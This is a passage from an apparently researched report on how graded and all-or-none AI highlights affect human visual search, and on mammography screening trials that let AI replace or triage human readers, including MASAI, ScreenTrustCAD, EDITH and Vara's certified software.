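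The last three experiments used black-and-white satellite photographs and a real neural network for detecting McDonald's restaurants. The network scored every 100-by-100-pixel patch on how likely it was to contain a restaurant. Kneusel and Mozer assigned each score to the pixel at the centre of its patch, blurred the resulting map, and used it to set how strongly each pixel was tinted red. The pixels kept their original lightness, so people could still see a building under a deep red tint.

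The software made hard highlights from the same map by drawing a red square around the highest-scoring place, excluding the area around it, and repeating this until no remaining score reached 0.5. The photographs had six squares on average and no more than one restaurant each, so at least five in six squares were false.

### Weak detectors and handwritten digits

Experiment 3 compared graded with all-or-none highlights using poor detectors (d′ of 0.75, 1.00 or 1.25). Forty-one people had 15 seconds to click on the ten 2s in a grid of 100 digits. With the weakest detector, a threshold of 0.5 would highlight about six of the ten 2s and 32 of the 90 other digits.

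People found more 2s with soft highlights than with hard ones, and the advantage was small to medium. Hard highlights were barely better than none. In an earlier experiment, soft highlights from the weakest detector had cut the time to find eight 2s from 11.4 to 10.7 seconds, though Kneusel and Mozer warn that they tried several measures before finding this difference.

The hard highlights in experiment 3 made every digit below the threshold faint, as if it had scored 0.2, whereas a box on an X-ray leaves the rest of the image unchanged. This may have made the unmarked 2s harder to find than they would have been with boxes. Participants also knew that there were ten 2s, so they didn't have to decide when to stop, and the experiment could not test whether highlights make people quit early.

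Experiment 4 did let people decide when to stop searching, but it tested only soft highlights. Each grid contained zero, one or two 2s. People missed fewer 2s as the detector improved, and highlights did not change how long they searched grids without a 2. Random shading seemed to make people miss more 2s than no shading did, so soft highlights from a useless detector may do harm.

### Restaurants in satellite photographs

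In experiment 5, every photograph contained a restaurant, and people clicked until they found it. One group took 5.4 seconds with soft highlights and 9.7 without any. Another took 5.2 seconds with soft highlights and 7.4 with hard ones. People found a restaurant faster when the detector had given it a high score. This link was strongest with soft highlights, so people were using the gradation. Soft highlights therefore helped less with the restaurants the detector was least sure about.

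Experiments 6 and 7 each had 90 participants, and a third of the photographs had no restaurant. In experiment 6, a buzzer sounded after each wrong click, and participants could try again or give up. In experiment 7, participants gave one answer and then learned whether it was right.

| | No highlights | Hard highlights | Soft highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 6: restaurants found | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
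| Experiment 6: time to give up when there was no restaurant | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Experiment 7: restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Experiment 7: d′, all participants pooled | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

About a quarter of the restaurants scored below 0.5, too low for a box. In experiment 6, people found more of these with soft highlights than with hard ones or none, so a faint tint seems to have helped where a box was missing. But hard highlights did not make people miss more of these restaurants than they missed without highlights, although Kneusel and Mozer had expected them to. The result supports soft highlights as a better aid to search, but not as a cure for over-reliance, because these participants showed no sign of it.

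There are three possible reasons. Each person saw only about two low-scoring restaurants with each kind of highlight, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. With so many false boxes, people may never have trusted the boxes enough to neglect the rest of the photograph. Unlike radiologists, they also learned at once, from the buzzer, when a boxed building was the wrong one, which gave them a reason to look elsewhere.

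To calculate d′ in experiment 7, Kneusel and Mozer had to allow for the many places in a photograph where a false alarm could occur. They treated each photograph as 100 patches and converted *F*, the share of restaurant-free photographs with a false alarm, into a rate per patch:

*f* = 1 − (1 − *F*)<sup>1/100</sup>

For example, false alarms on 20% of photographs would become a rate of about 0.2% per patch. By this measure, people with either kind of highlight outperformed both people without highlights and the detector alone, whose d′ was 1.97 or 2.19 depending on its threshold. Soft highlights had a marginal advantage over hard ones. When Kneusel and Mozer averaged individual participants' d′, it was 2.60 with soft highlights and 2.45 with hard ones. The p-value was 0.057 or 0.045, depending on how they adjusted for the small number of photographs each person saw.

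The pooled figures are also inconsistent. Finding 34% of the restaurants instead of 18% raises d′ by about 0.5. Kneusel and Mozer write that false alarms rose too, which should have made the gain smaller, but their table shows a gain of 0.8. Either false alarms fell or one of the published figures is wrong. If the d′ of 1.90 for people without highlights is correct and false alarms did not fall, d′ with soft highlights was at most about 2.4, which is only slightly better than the detector alone.

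Soft highlights also made people search photographs without restaurants for 1.7 seconds (18%) longer than hard highlights did. In breast screening, where cancers are rare, a similar delay would affect almost every reading. Some of the extra time might be useful, since people in Moher's letter search missed uncircled targets by giving up too soon. But people may also have spent it checking faint tints on things that weren't restaurants.

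None of the participants were trained image analysts. Kneusel and Mozer recruited them online and leave open how much experts would benefit from either kind of highlight.

The finding that people with highlights outperform the detector may not hold for everyone. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Deza, Surana and Eckstein had 120 people look for armed figures in computer-generated outdoor scenes, with and without boxes from a detector. People who found more targets than the detector also outperformed it overall. Weaker searchers did not, even with its boxes. The boxes showed no scores, so the experiment did not test whether grading them would help.

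### Graded rings around coloured dots

On the satellite photographs, the soft highlights tinted an area and the hard ones outlined it, so they differed in more than grading. Kneusel and Mozer point to a more controlled comparison from 2016 by Corbin Cunningham, Trafton Drew and Jeremy Wolfe, who used rings for both. People saw six clusters of coloured dots, picked the one most likely to be the target, and rated how sure they were. The dots in a target tended to be redder. A hard ring appeared around 90% of the targets and 10% of the other clusters. With soft highlights, every cluster had a ring, which ranged from grey to bright turquoise as the detector's signal grew stronger.

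The detector's signal was independent of the dots' colours, so it always gave people information they could not see for themselves. A threshold discards part of that information. With these rates, a hard ring multiplies the odds that a cluster is the target by nine, and the lack of a ring divides them by nine. But a target and another cluster are equally likely to produce a signal exactly at the threshold, so that signal should not change the odds. Graded rings let people give borderline signals less weight.

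In the first experiment, 14 people had a higher AUC with soft rings than with hard ones, without taking longer. In the second, 12 people searched displays in which targets were either common or present only 10% of the time. Soft rings had a modest advantage, which was statistically significant over hard rings with a low threshold but not over those with a higher one. With every type of ring, people still missed more targets when targets were rare (the low-prevalence effect).

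The third experiment, with 15 people, tested a compromise between graded and all-or-none marks. The marks, now coloured asterisks, were graded for clusters above the threshold and white for the rest. People did better with this version than with all-or-none marks, and not significantly worse than when every mark was graded. So most of the benefit seems to have come from grading the strong signals rather than from revealing the weak ones.

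The satellite experiment suggests otherwise, since soft highlights helped people find restaurants that scored below the threshold. The most likely explanation is that the dot clusters were in plain view, so people only had to judge them. A restaurant in a crowded photograph was easy to overlook, and even a faint tint might lead people to it. Similarly, the circles in Drew's letter experiments helped when letters were hard to see but not when they were obvious.

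### Marks shown only when the reader asks

Soft highlights still draw attention to some places at the expense of others. Marks that appear only on request, like those Drew's group tested with rare letters, avoid this. Mammography researchers call this approach *interactive CAD*. The software shows an outline and a score when the reader clicks on a place the detector has also rated as suspicious.

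*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes an early test in which four screening radiologists and five other people with some mammogram-reading skill read 120 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. Forty of the mammograms contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. The researchers measured the average share of cancers that readers located at false-positive rates of up to 10%.

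| | Without CAD | With marks on request | Scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All nine readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain was significant and reading took no longer, but most of the improvement came from the non-radiologists. One radiologist did worse with the system. The last column shows the results when the researchers took a weighted average of each reader's own scores and the detector's, without showing readers the detector's scores. For the radiologists, this worked slightly better than letting them see the scores. With only four radiologists, the difference may be due to chance, but it may also mean that they gave the detector's scores too little weight.

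The detector correctly marked 41 regions, but the average reader neither clicked on nor reported five of them. Marks that appear only when a reader clicks on a region cannot prevent this kind of oversight.

A larger Dutch study, led by Rianne Hupse, followed in 2012. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms twice, once with ordinary outlines and once with marks on request. The readers' performance, measured by a version of the AUC that covers only low false-positive rates, was 0.57 unaided, did not change with the ordinary outlines, and rose to 0.62 with marks on request.

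The marks on request came with scores and the ordinary outlines did not, so the scores, rather than the timing, could have produced some or all of the benefit. The unaided readings also came from the session with ordinary outlines, before the outlines appeared. Readers may have searched less carefully because they knew the outlines were coming, which would have made marks on request look better than they were.

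Non-experts have benefited less. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, had people search artificial images for clusters of bright specks. They found 67.3% of the clusters without marks and 65.7% when they could request marks, a difference that could easily be chance. When they asked about a place and no mark appeared, they reported a cluster there only about 1% of the time. They were usually right not to report one, since the detector had marked 36 of the 40 clusters, but the lack of a mark still reassured them even though marks appeared only on request.

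Participants were more likely to follow marks with higher scores, although those marks were no more likely to be correct. Du-Crow and colleagues had based the score of each correct mark on how many people in an earlier experiment had found that cluster unaided, and had given the false marks random scores from the same distribution. The clusters that people most needed help with therefore had the lowest scores. In Cunningham's experiment, by contrast, the scores contained new information. Together, the results suggest that people will use a graded cue whether or not it is informative.

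In a second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues added a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. People spent more time on images with high scores and less on images with low scores. On images scoring above 7, they raised at least a third more false alarms but did not find significantly more clusters.

Sabo and Sarno (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, compared all three designs with 50 students, who searched for a T in layered displays that imitated tomosynthesis. Students given either hard circles or graded circles, which had printed probabilities, found more targets and answered about 17 seconds sooner than the others. Students who had to request the marks did no better than students who had none. Sabo and Sarno report no advantage of the graded circles over the hard ones, but with about ten students per design, they could have detected only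 a large advantage.

### Printed scores and hidden findings

Commercial mammography software already had graded marks in the 2000s. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, the marks were larger when the detector's score was higher. Among women with cancer whose mass was correctly marked, readers recalled 94% when the mark was large and 71% when it was small. Among healthy women with a mass mark, they recalled 10% and 5%. Again, readers may have been responding to the image rather than to the mark.

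*Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) compared different displays of the same detector's findings. Five trainee radiologists read 249 chest X-rays three times with a commercial AI program, which showed its findings as an outline with a printed score, as a heat map ranging from blue to red, or as both.

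| | Outline and score | Heat map | Both | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Share of individual abnormalities found | 63.9% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 81.4% |

Specificity was about 89% with every display and 70% for the AI alone. The trainees found significantly more abnormalities with the heat map than with the outline, even though both showed the detector's confidence. A colour people see at a glance may therefore work better than a number they have to read. The difference between the two displays was small compared with the gap between the trainees and the AI, which suggests that the trainees rejected many correct marks whatever the display. Hong and colleagues did not test the trainees without AI or with plain outlines, so the experiment does not show how much the grading helped.

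All three displays left out any finding that scored below 15%, the manufacturer's default. The same company's mammography software, which Taib's readers used, had a cut-off of 10. Like Cunningham's compromise, these products grade the findings above the cut-off and leave everything else unmarked. In the invented chest X-ray from the start of this report, printed scores would distinguish the nodule at A from the crossing ribs at B, but the nodule at C, just below the threshold, would still be unmarked, like clear lung.

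Printed scores are therefore better suited to reducing distrust than over-reliance. A radiologist can dismiss a mark that scores 20 without learning to ignore one that scores 90. But targets that score below the cut-off still get no mark, just as in an all-or-none display. Cunningham's results suggest that this matters little when people have already noticed the target, while the satellite experiment suggests that it may matter more when they have not.

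Showing lower scores also has drawbacks. In screening, nearly all faint tints would be on healthy tissue. Readers can also dismiss a finding because its score is low, as they may have done with the marks scoring 35 in Taib's experiment.

### High confidence in wrong answers

In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists asked for both heat maps and confidence levels, though they disagreed about how much each mattered. Some evidence supports showing both. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. One group saw only an AI score for each whole image, which cannot show where to look, however finely graded it is. The other group also saw a heat map of where the AI had found something suspicious.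 Adding the heat map improved radiologists' performance by 4.7 percentage points, and the same comparison with factory workers inspecting circuit boards showed an improvement of 7.7 points.

Confidence scores can reduce over-reliance only if they tend to be low when the software is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the AI gave one patient a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. Radiologists in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reported changing their initial decisions when the AI was 70–80% certain and its heat map looked plausible, so a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence could sway them too.

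In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI that displayed an uncertainty score with each prediction. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions with low uncertainty, so the score itself may have misled the experts in some cases.

Software can also highlight where its output is uncertain instead of highlighting likely targets. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people corrected boxes that an AI had drawn around objects in driving scenes. For some participants, the edges of each box ranged from blue, where the AI's uncertainty about their position was low, to red, where it was high. They corrected high-uncertainty boxes more often than the other participants did and left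 more of the low-uncertainty ones unchanged. They were also 7% faster, and their boxes overlapped the correct ones by an average of 89.0%, compared with 88.3% without the colours. The gain was small, and the colours could not draw attention to objects the AI had not boxed.

The mammography tool that researchers presented at the 2026 radiology conference applies a similar idea to whole cases. According to Hall, it assigns each mammogram to one of three zones. In two of them, it presents the AI's positive or negative verdict as reliable. In the third, it advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, reported an average sensitivity of 95% with the tool, compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. (The article's summary gives 93% for the tool.)

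Human readers appear to have tested the tool, since the comparison includes unaided readings and Bahl calls for "larger reader studies", but Hall does not say how many readers or cases there were. The cases were not typical of screening. Without AI, about a third of the women whom readers cleared had cancer (66.4% of negative readings were correct). Specificity and AUC did not change significantly with AI. The tool may have made readers more willing to recall women without making them much better at recognising cancer, or the study may have been too small to detect an improvement.

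The tool's advice could reduce over-reliance when the AI's confidence is low, but not when the AI is wrong with high confidence. Volunteers in Patterson and Kunar's experiment seem to have found explicit negative messages more reassuring than an absence of marks, and a radiologist may react the same way to a "reliable" negative result on a mammogram.

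## Letting the machine search alone

If highlights distort how people search an image, one remedy is to let the machine search alone. Kneusel and Mozer wrote in 2016 that experts in medicine and remote sensing were "not yet willing or able" to do this. That is less true now. In a Swedish trial, an AI program reading mammograms by itself would have led to almost as many cancer diagnoses as pairs of radiologists did. Two companies also have European certification for software that reports some X-rays as normal without a radiologist. But in the largest screening trials, at least one person still looks at every mammogram.

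"AI screening" can refer to very different arrangements. The most useful question about each is who looks at the images the AI classifies as normal, because any cancer the AI misses will be among them.

### One radiologist instead of two

Swedish screening normally uses double reading. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

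In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The researchers told radiologists to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious places on examinations that scored 8 or more, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The marks therefore could not draw attention away from the rest of the breast during the first search, although a low score might still have made a radiologist search less carefully.

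The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening does not find and that are diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported these final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and the table combines them with the earlier ones. The interval cancer counts are the published rates multiplied by the number of women.

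| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, found 76 more cancers and made 83 more recalls. That is about one extra recall for each extra cancer, compared with 11 in McCabe's American study.

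The difference in interval cancers is much less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, wrongly describes "significant decreases" in interval cancers. The researchers aimed only to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit.

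Two randomly chosen groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance could explain part of the gap. Most of it probably reflects cancers in the second group that neither screening nor symptoms had revealed. Some of these will appear at a later screening, which would mean that the true sensitivity of double reading was lower than 73.8%. Others might never cause harm, in which case finding similar cancers in the AI group was no benefit.

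The kinds of cancer suggest that many of the 76 extra ones mattered. Of these, 53 were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, with no increase in the lowest grade. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), though the trial was not designed to test that difference.

MASAI is good evidence that a programme with AI can drop most of its second readings, but it does not show that the first reading can go too. Jessie Gommers, lead author on the final results, makes a similarly limited claim in AJMC's *Change is Coming*, that the results may justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

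### A reader that the radiologists could not see

MASAI's radiologists worked with the AI's scores in view, but in the ScreenTrustCAD trial the radiologists and the AI read separately, so the AI could not affect how anyone first searched an image. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which included 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each read every mammogram without knowing the others' conclusions. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's outlines and scores in front of them, then decided whether to recall the woman.

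Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what would have happened with fewer.

| Who did the first reading | Women flagged for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

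Replacing one radiologist with the AI led to 11 more cancers being detected and 73 fewer recalls. This is an alternative to removing the human altogether, because a person still searches every image and avoids the harm that marks can do to that search.

The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and led to about half as many recalls. It missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist had flagged, but flagged 19 that both had missed. The confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 7% lower than the two radiologists' to 4% higher. This is well within the limit of 15% lower that the researchers had set in advance, but that limit was generous, since it would have allowed the AI to miss 37 more cancers than the radiologists. Lunit, which makes the software, partly funded the trial.

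No woman in the trial had her mammogram read only by the AI. If the hospital had used the AI as the only reader, nobody would have looked at 52,419 of the mammograms (94%), but two radiologists would still have discussed each of the other 3,162 and decided whether to recall the woman.

The number of recalls might also have been higher in practice, without the opinions of two human readers. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, the radiologists who discussed it knew that neither human reader had seen anything wrong. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that this made them more likely to dismiss the AI's findings.

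The trial's figures support this suspicion. The AI flagged 1,898 women whom no radiologist had flagged, and the radiologists recalled 87 of them, or 5%. They recalled 40% of the women whom a radiologist had flagged. Many of the AI's flags were no doubt false, but 22% of the 87 recalled women had cancer, compared with 15% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. The radiologists seem to have demanded stronger evidence when only the AI had flagged a woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, also found that cancer was more common among recalled women flagged by the AI than among those flagged by a radiologist.

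If some of the other 1,811 women had cancer, distrust of the AI kept the screening from finding it, and the AI's total of 246 is too low. The researchers could not count those cancers, or the ones that all three readers missed, because only recalled women had further tests. They planned a follow-up after 23 months to look for these missed cancers.

### The British trial

The largest test so far, a trial called EDITH, began recruiting on 23 November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, while the trial's registration lists 660,000. The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) names Cambridge University Hospitals as the first of 30 planned sites. Fiona Gilbert, one of the researchers leading the trial, also led the 2008 British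 trial of single reading with the older software.

The registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes three arrangements, and a random draw determines which one each clinic uses on a given day. In the first, two experts read each mammogram, as they do now. In the second, the AI replaces one of the two experts. In the third, the AI reads first, then one expert reads the mammograms it rates as low-risk and two read those it rates as high-risk. When readers disagree, a third expert or a panel decides. Mammograms that get a very high score from the AI always go to this extra stage.

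At least one person therefore looks at every image. The registration also states that at least two human experts make the final decisions about cancer. That can only apply to women whose mammograms the single expert or the AI has flagged, since a mammogram that neither flags goes no further.

The two AI arrangements differ in whether experts know the AI's verdict as they search, which matters for over-reliance. The experts know it when the AI reads first, but when the AI acts as the second reader, the expert searches the image before the AI is used. The researchers will measure readers' behaviour and performance, and will compare each arrangement with standard reading. Comparing the two arrangements directly would not isolate the effect of knowing the verdict, because the number of readers also differs.

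The researchers want to know whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women without adding more than two recalls per 1,000. They took the first figure from MASAI's interim results, which *Augmentation or erosion?* gives as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. British women attend screening every three years, so the main analysis will come before the researchers have counted the interval cancers. It could show that AI finds more cancers without showing how many it misses. The last women are due to join in late 2028, so the full count of interval cancers won't be ready until the end of 2031 or later.

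### Images that nobody reads

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that can go further than any of these trials. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, if the software classifies a mammogram as clearly normal, it can report it without any radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist reads each of the remaining mammograms. Vara calls it the first certified product to do this for screening mammograms.

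The possible saving is large. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening images are normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The software will not clear all of these, because some normal breasts look suspicious, and how many it clears depends on the threshold. Certification shows only that a company may sell the product for this purpose, not that a screening programme has adopted it.

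Chest X-rays came first. In 2022 Oxipit received European clearance for ChestLink, which reports on X-rays it classifies as free of abnormalities and leaves the rest to radiologists. The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* notes that radiologists had spent several years resisting attempts to fully automate parts of their job. The United States took a more cautious step. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to software that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. This status speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow Aidoc to sell the software.

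The table shows which readings people still make under each arrangement for breast screening.

| Arrangement | If the AI considers the mammogram normal or low-risk | If the AI considers it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist reads it | Two radiologists read it |
| ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and the AI | One radiologist reads it | One radiologist reads it and two discuss it |
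| ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone (calculated) | Nobody reads it | Two radiologists discuss it |
| EDITH, AI as second reader | One expert reads it | One expert reads it, and others decide if that expert disagrees |
| EDITH, AI reads first | One expert reads it | Two experts read it |
| Vara's certified use | Nobody reads it | At least one radiologist reads it |

A Norwegian study suggests how many cancers might be missed if AI cleared some images without a radiologist seeing them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) summarises the study, in which researchers retrospectively ran a commercial AI on 30,724 examinations from the national screening programme. Using the AI to choose which examinations radiologists should read could have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Reading every examination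 once instead of twice would save only 50%, so to save 70%, radiologists would have to leave at least 40% of examinations unread.

Standard double reading in MASAI found five cancers per 1,000 women, so a loss of 2.7% would be about one cancer in every 7,400 women screened. Standard reading also left 13 interval cancers among the same number of women, and the AI would need to prevent only a small share of those to make up for the cancers it lost. But the 2.7% comes from a simulation, and nobody knows whether radiologists would read the remaining examinations as well as before.

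### Suitcases and satellite photographs

Airports let machines clear images long before breast clinics considered it. At large airports, explosives detectors scan suitcases bound for the hold, and security officers usually look at a suitcase's X-ray only if the detector raises an alarm.

Cabin bags are different because officers must also look for knives, guns and other items that an explosives detector is not built to find. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler et al., 2018) compared two ways of adding such a detector. In one, the detector highlighted a suspicious area and the officer decided whether the alarm was real. In the other, the detector's alarm was final. The second arrangement detected more explosives, with slightly more false alarms, probably because officers who can overrule an alarm sometimes overrule a correct one, as radiologists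 do with marks on mammograms.

The gain also depended on the officers' existing skill. Experienced officers were good at finding complete bombs without help, and the detector improved only their detection of bare explosive material. Officers with less than a year's experience improved at both.

Explosives detection is the clearest case for letting a machine decide, but its conditions are unusually favourable. Detectors measure properties of the material, such as its density, while a tumour may differ only subtly from healthy tissue. A false alarm leads to a bag search that takes a few minutes, whereas one in breast screening can lead to a biopsy.

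AI has also begun to do some satellite imagery work alone. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the agency had begun distributing some standardised intelligence products that AI had generated without human involvement. Kneusel and Mozer's description of remote-sensing experts therefore no longer fits all of the work. Whitworth's statement doesn't establish how accurate those products are or whether an AI could replace an analyst looking for something unexpected.

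### Reasons to think it unsafe

Unfamiliar findings are the most obvious danger. Software learns from examples, and there are few examples of rare cancers or unusual anatomy. ScreenTrustCAD excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software on them, and EDITH gives such women two human readers, whichever arrangement their clinic uses. Dembrower and colleagues also argue that AI should not read alone until the process accounts for earlier mammograms, current symptoms and previous cancer.

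The best reply is that people are also poor at finding rare things, and that the software can pass anything unusual to a radiologist. Earlier mammograms may also matter less than Dembrower and colleagues suppose. In the Norwegian study, giving the AI a woman's earlier scans made no significant difference to its accuracy. Symptoms are harder to dismiss, because a lump a woman can feel may not show on her mammogram, but a clinic could send every woman who reports one to a radiologist. The reply is weakest in assuming that the software can recognise an unusual image. A program can be highly confident and wrong, and if it clears an image that no radiologist sees, nobody will catch the mistake.

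Performance can also vary between hospitals and between software versions. For ScreenTrustCAD, the researchers used old mammograms to set the threshold so that one radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. In the trial, the radiologist and the AI found 4% more. That error was harmless, but another might not be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of one program, both scoring from 1 to 10, on examinations from Norway. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. A clinic that cleared all lower-scored examinations without a radiologist reading them would have missed 13% of those cancers with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one.

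Radiologists vary as well. Dembrower and colleagues cite an earlier Swedish study in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. A program applies the same standard at all times. However, a fault in the software affects every woman at the clinic, while a weak radiologist affects only some of them and usually has a second reader.

Monitoring is the obvious remedy. In an RSNA press release, Yan Chen, one of Taib's co-authors on the automation bias study, calls it vital because AI performance can drift over time. Vara's product includes a system that sets the threshold for each site and monitors changes in the equipment and in daily performance. Checking a sample of the cleared images would add little. Suppose a programme clears 50,000 mammograms a year without a radiologist seeing them, and one in 5,000 shows a cancer that a radiologist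 would have found, so ten women's cancers are missed each year. If radiologists recheck a random 5% of the cleared images, they will find one missed cancer every two years on average. If the AI missed twice as many, they would find about one a year, and it would take many years to be sure that anything had changed. Tracking the AI's scores should reveal a sudden shift much sooner, though not a type of cancer that the software has always missed.

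### Reasons to think it unproven

Much of the official caution is about AI being unproven, which is a weaker objection than its being dangerous and one that better evidence could settle. The UK National Screening Committee holds that the evidence on AI's accuracy, and on its effects across the whole of screening, is not yet strong enough, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. Gilbert and other experts took a similar view in Newnham College's *Newnham report sets out roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in radiology*, calling for a trial at several hospitals with products from several companies before any programme adopted AI. The EDITH trial is close to what they proposed. It will use five AI products, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*.

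Earlier results disagree, which justifies some of that caution. Radiologists at a screening unit in Derby tested an AI program against their own readers, and the program recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that Clarisse de Vries and colleagues simulated 17 ways of adding AI to British screening. The best used AI both in place of a human reader and as an extra check. RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography* describes a simulation by Elhakim and colleagues in which replacing the second reader with AI slightly lowered sensitivity. Different products, thresholds and populations could each explain the disagreement.

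EDITH's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) gives the women who take part a more confident account, saying that tests have found the AI to be as accurate as a human expert. That is consistent with ScreenTrustCAD but not with the Derby result. The trial is needed partly because an AI that matches experts at one hospital may not match them at another.

MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD both support replacing one of two human readers with AI, and professional opinion has begun to follow. A July 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, treats MASAI as confirming the future role of "artificial intelligence-supported reading", in which people read with AI's help. The evidence for letting AI clear images that nobody reads is weaker and comes mostly from calculation. ScreenTrustCAD's figures for the AI alone come from women whose mammograms two radiologists also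 read, and the Norwegian figures come from a simulation. Both are encouraging, but neither could show what happens when people know that no colleague will look.

Better detection also does not guarantee a better outcome. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* describes an NHS trial, reported in March 2026, in which AI moved abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Patients with lung cancer were not diagnosed any sooner, because the rest of the hospital could not respond faster to the AI's alerts.

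### Reasons it may be unwelcome

Legal liability is one objection that would remain even if the AI were more accurate than any radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues point out that if AI read mammograms alone, no qualified doctor would assess most of them, and ask who would then be medically responsible.

The best reply is that the law can already hold manufacturers responsible for their products. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that makes companies liable for defective software, including AI, even if they were not negligent. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. But a missed cancer does not show that the software was defective, since every reader misses some. A woman would have to show that the software performed worse than people were entitled to expect, which is hard to do from one mammogram. The hospital may also share responsibility, because it chooses the product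 and has to keep its equipment within the limits for which the software was tested. These problems make it harder to decide who should pay after a mistake, but they do not make mistakes more likely.

In a survey of 922 Dutch women that Ongena and colleagues published in 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, more than three-quarters opposed having AI read mammograms with no radiologist involved. Katharine Halliday, then president of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, said in the *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH* that patients must trust AI and find it acceptable.

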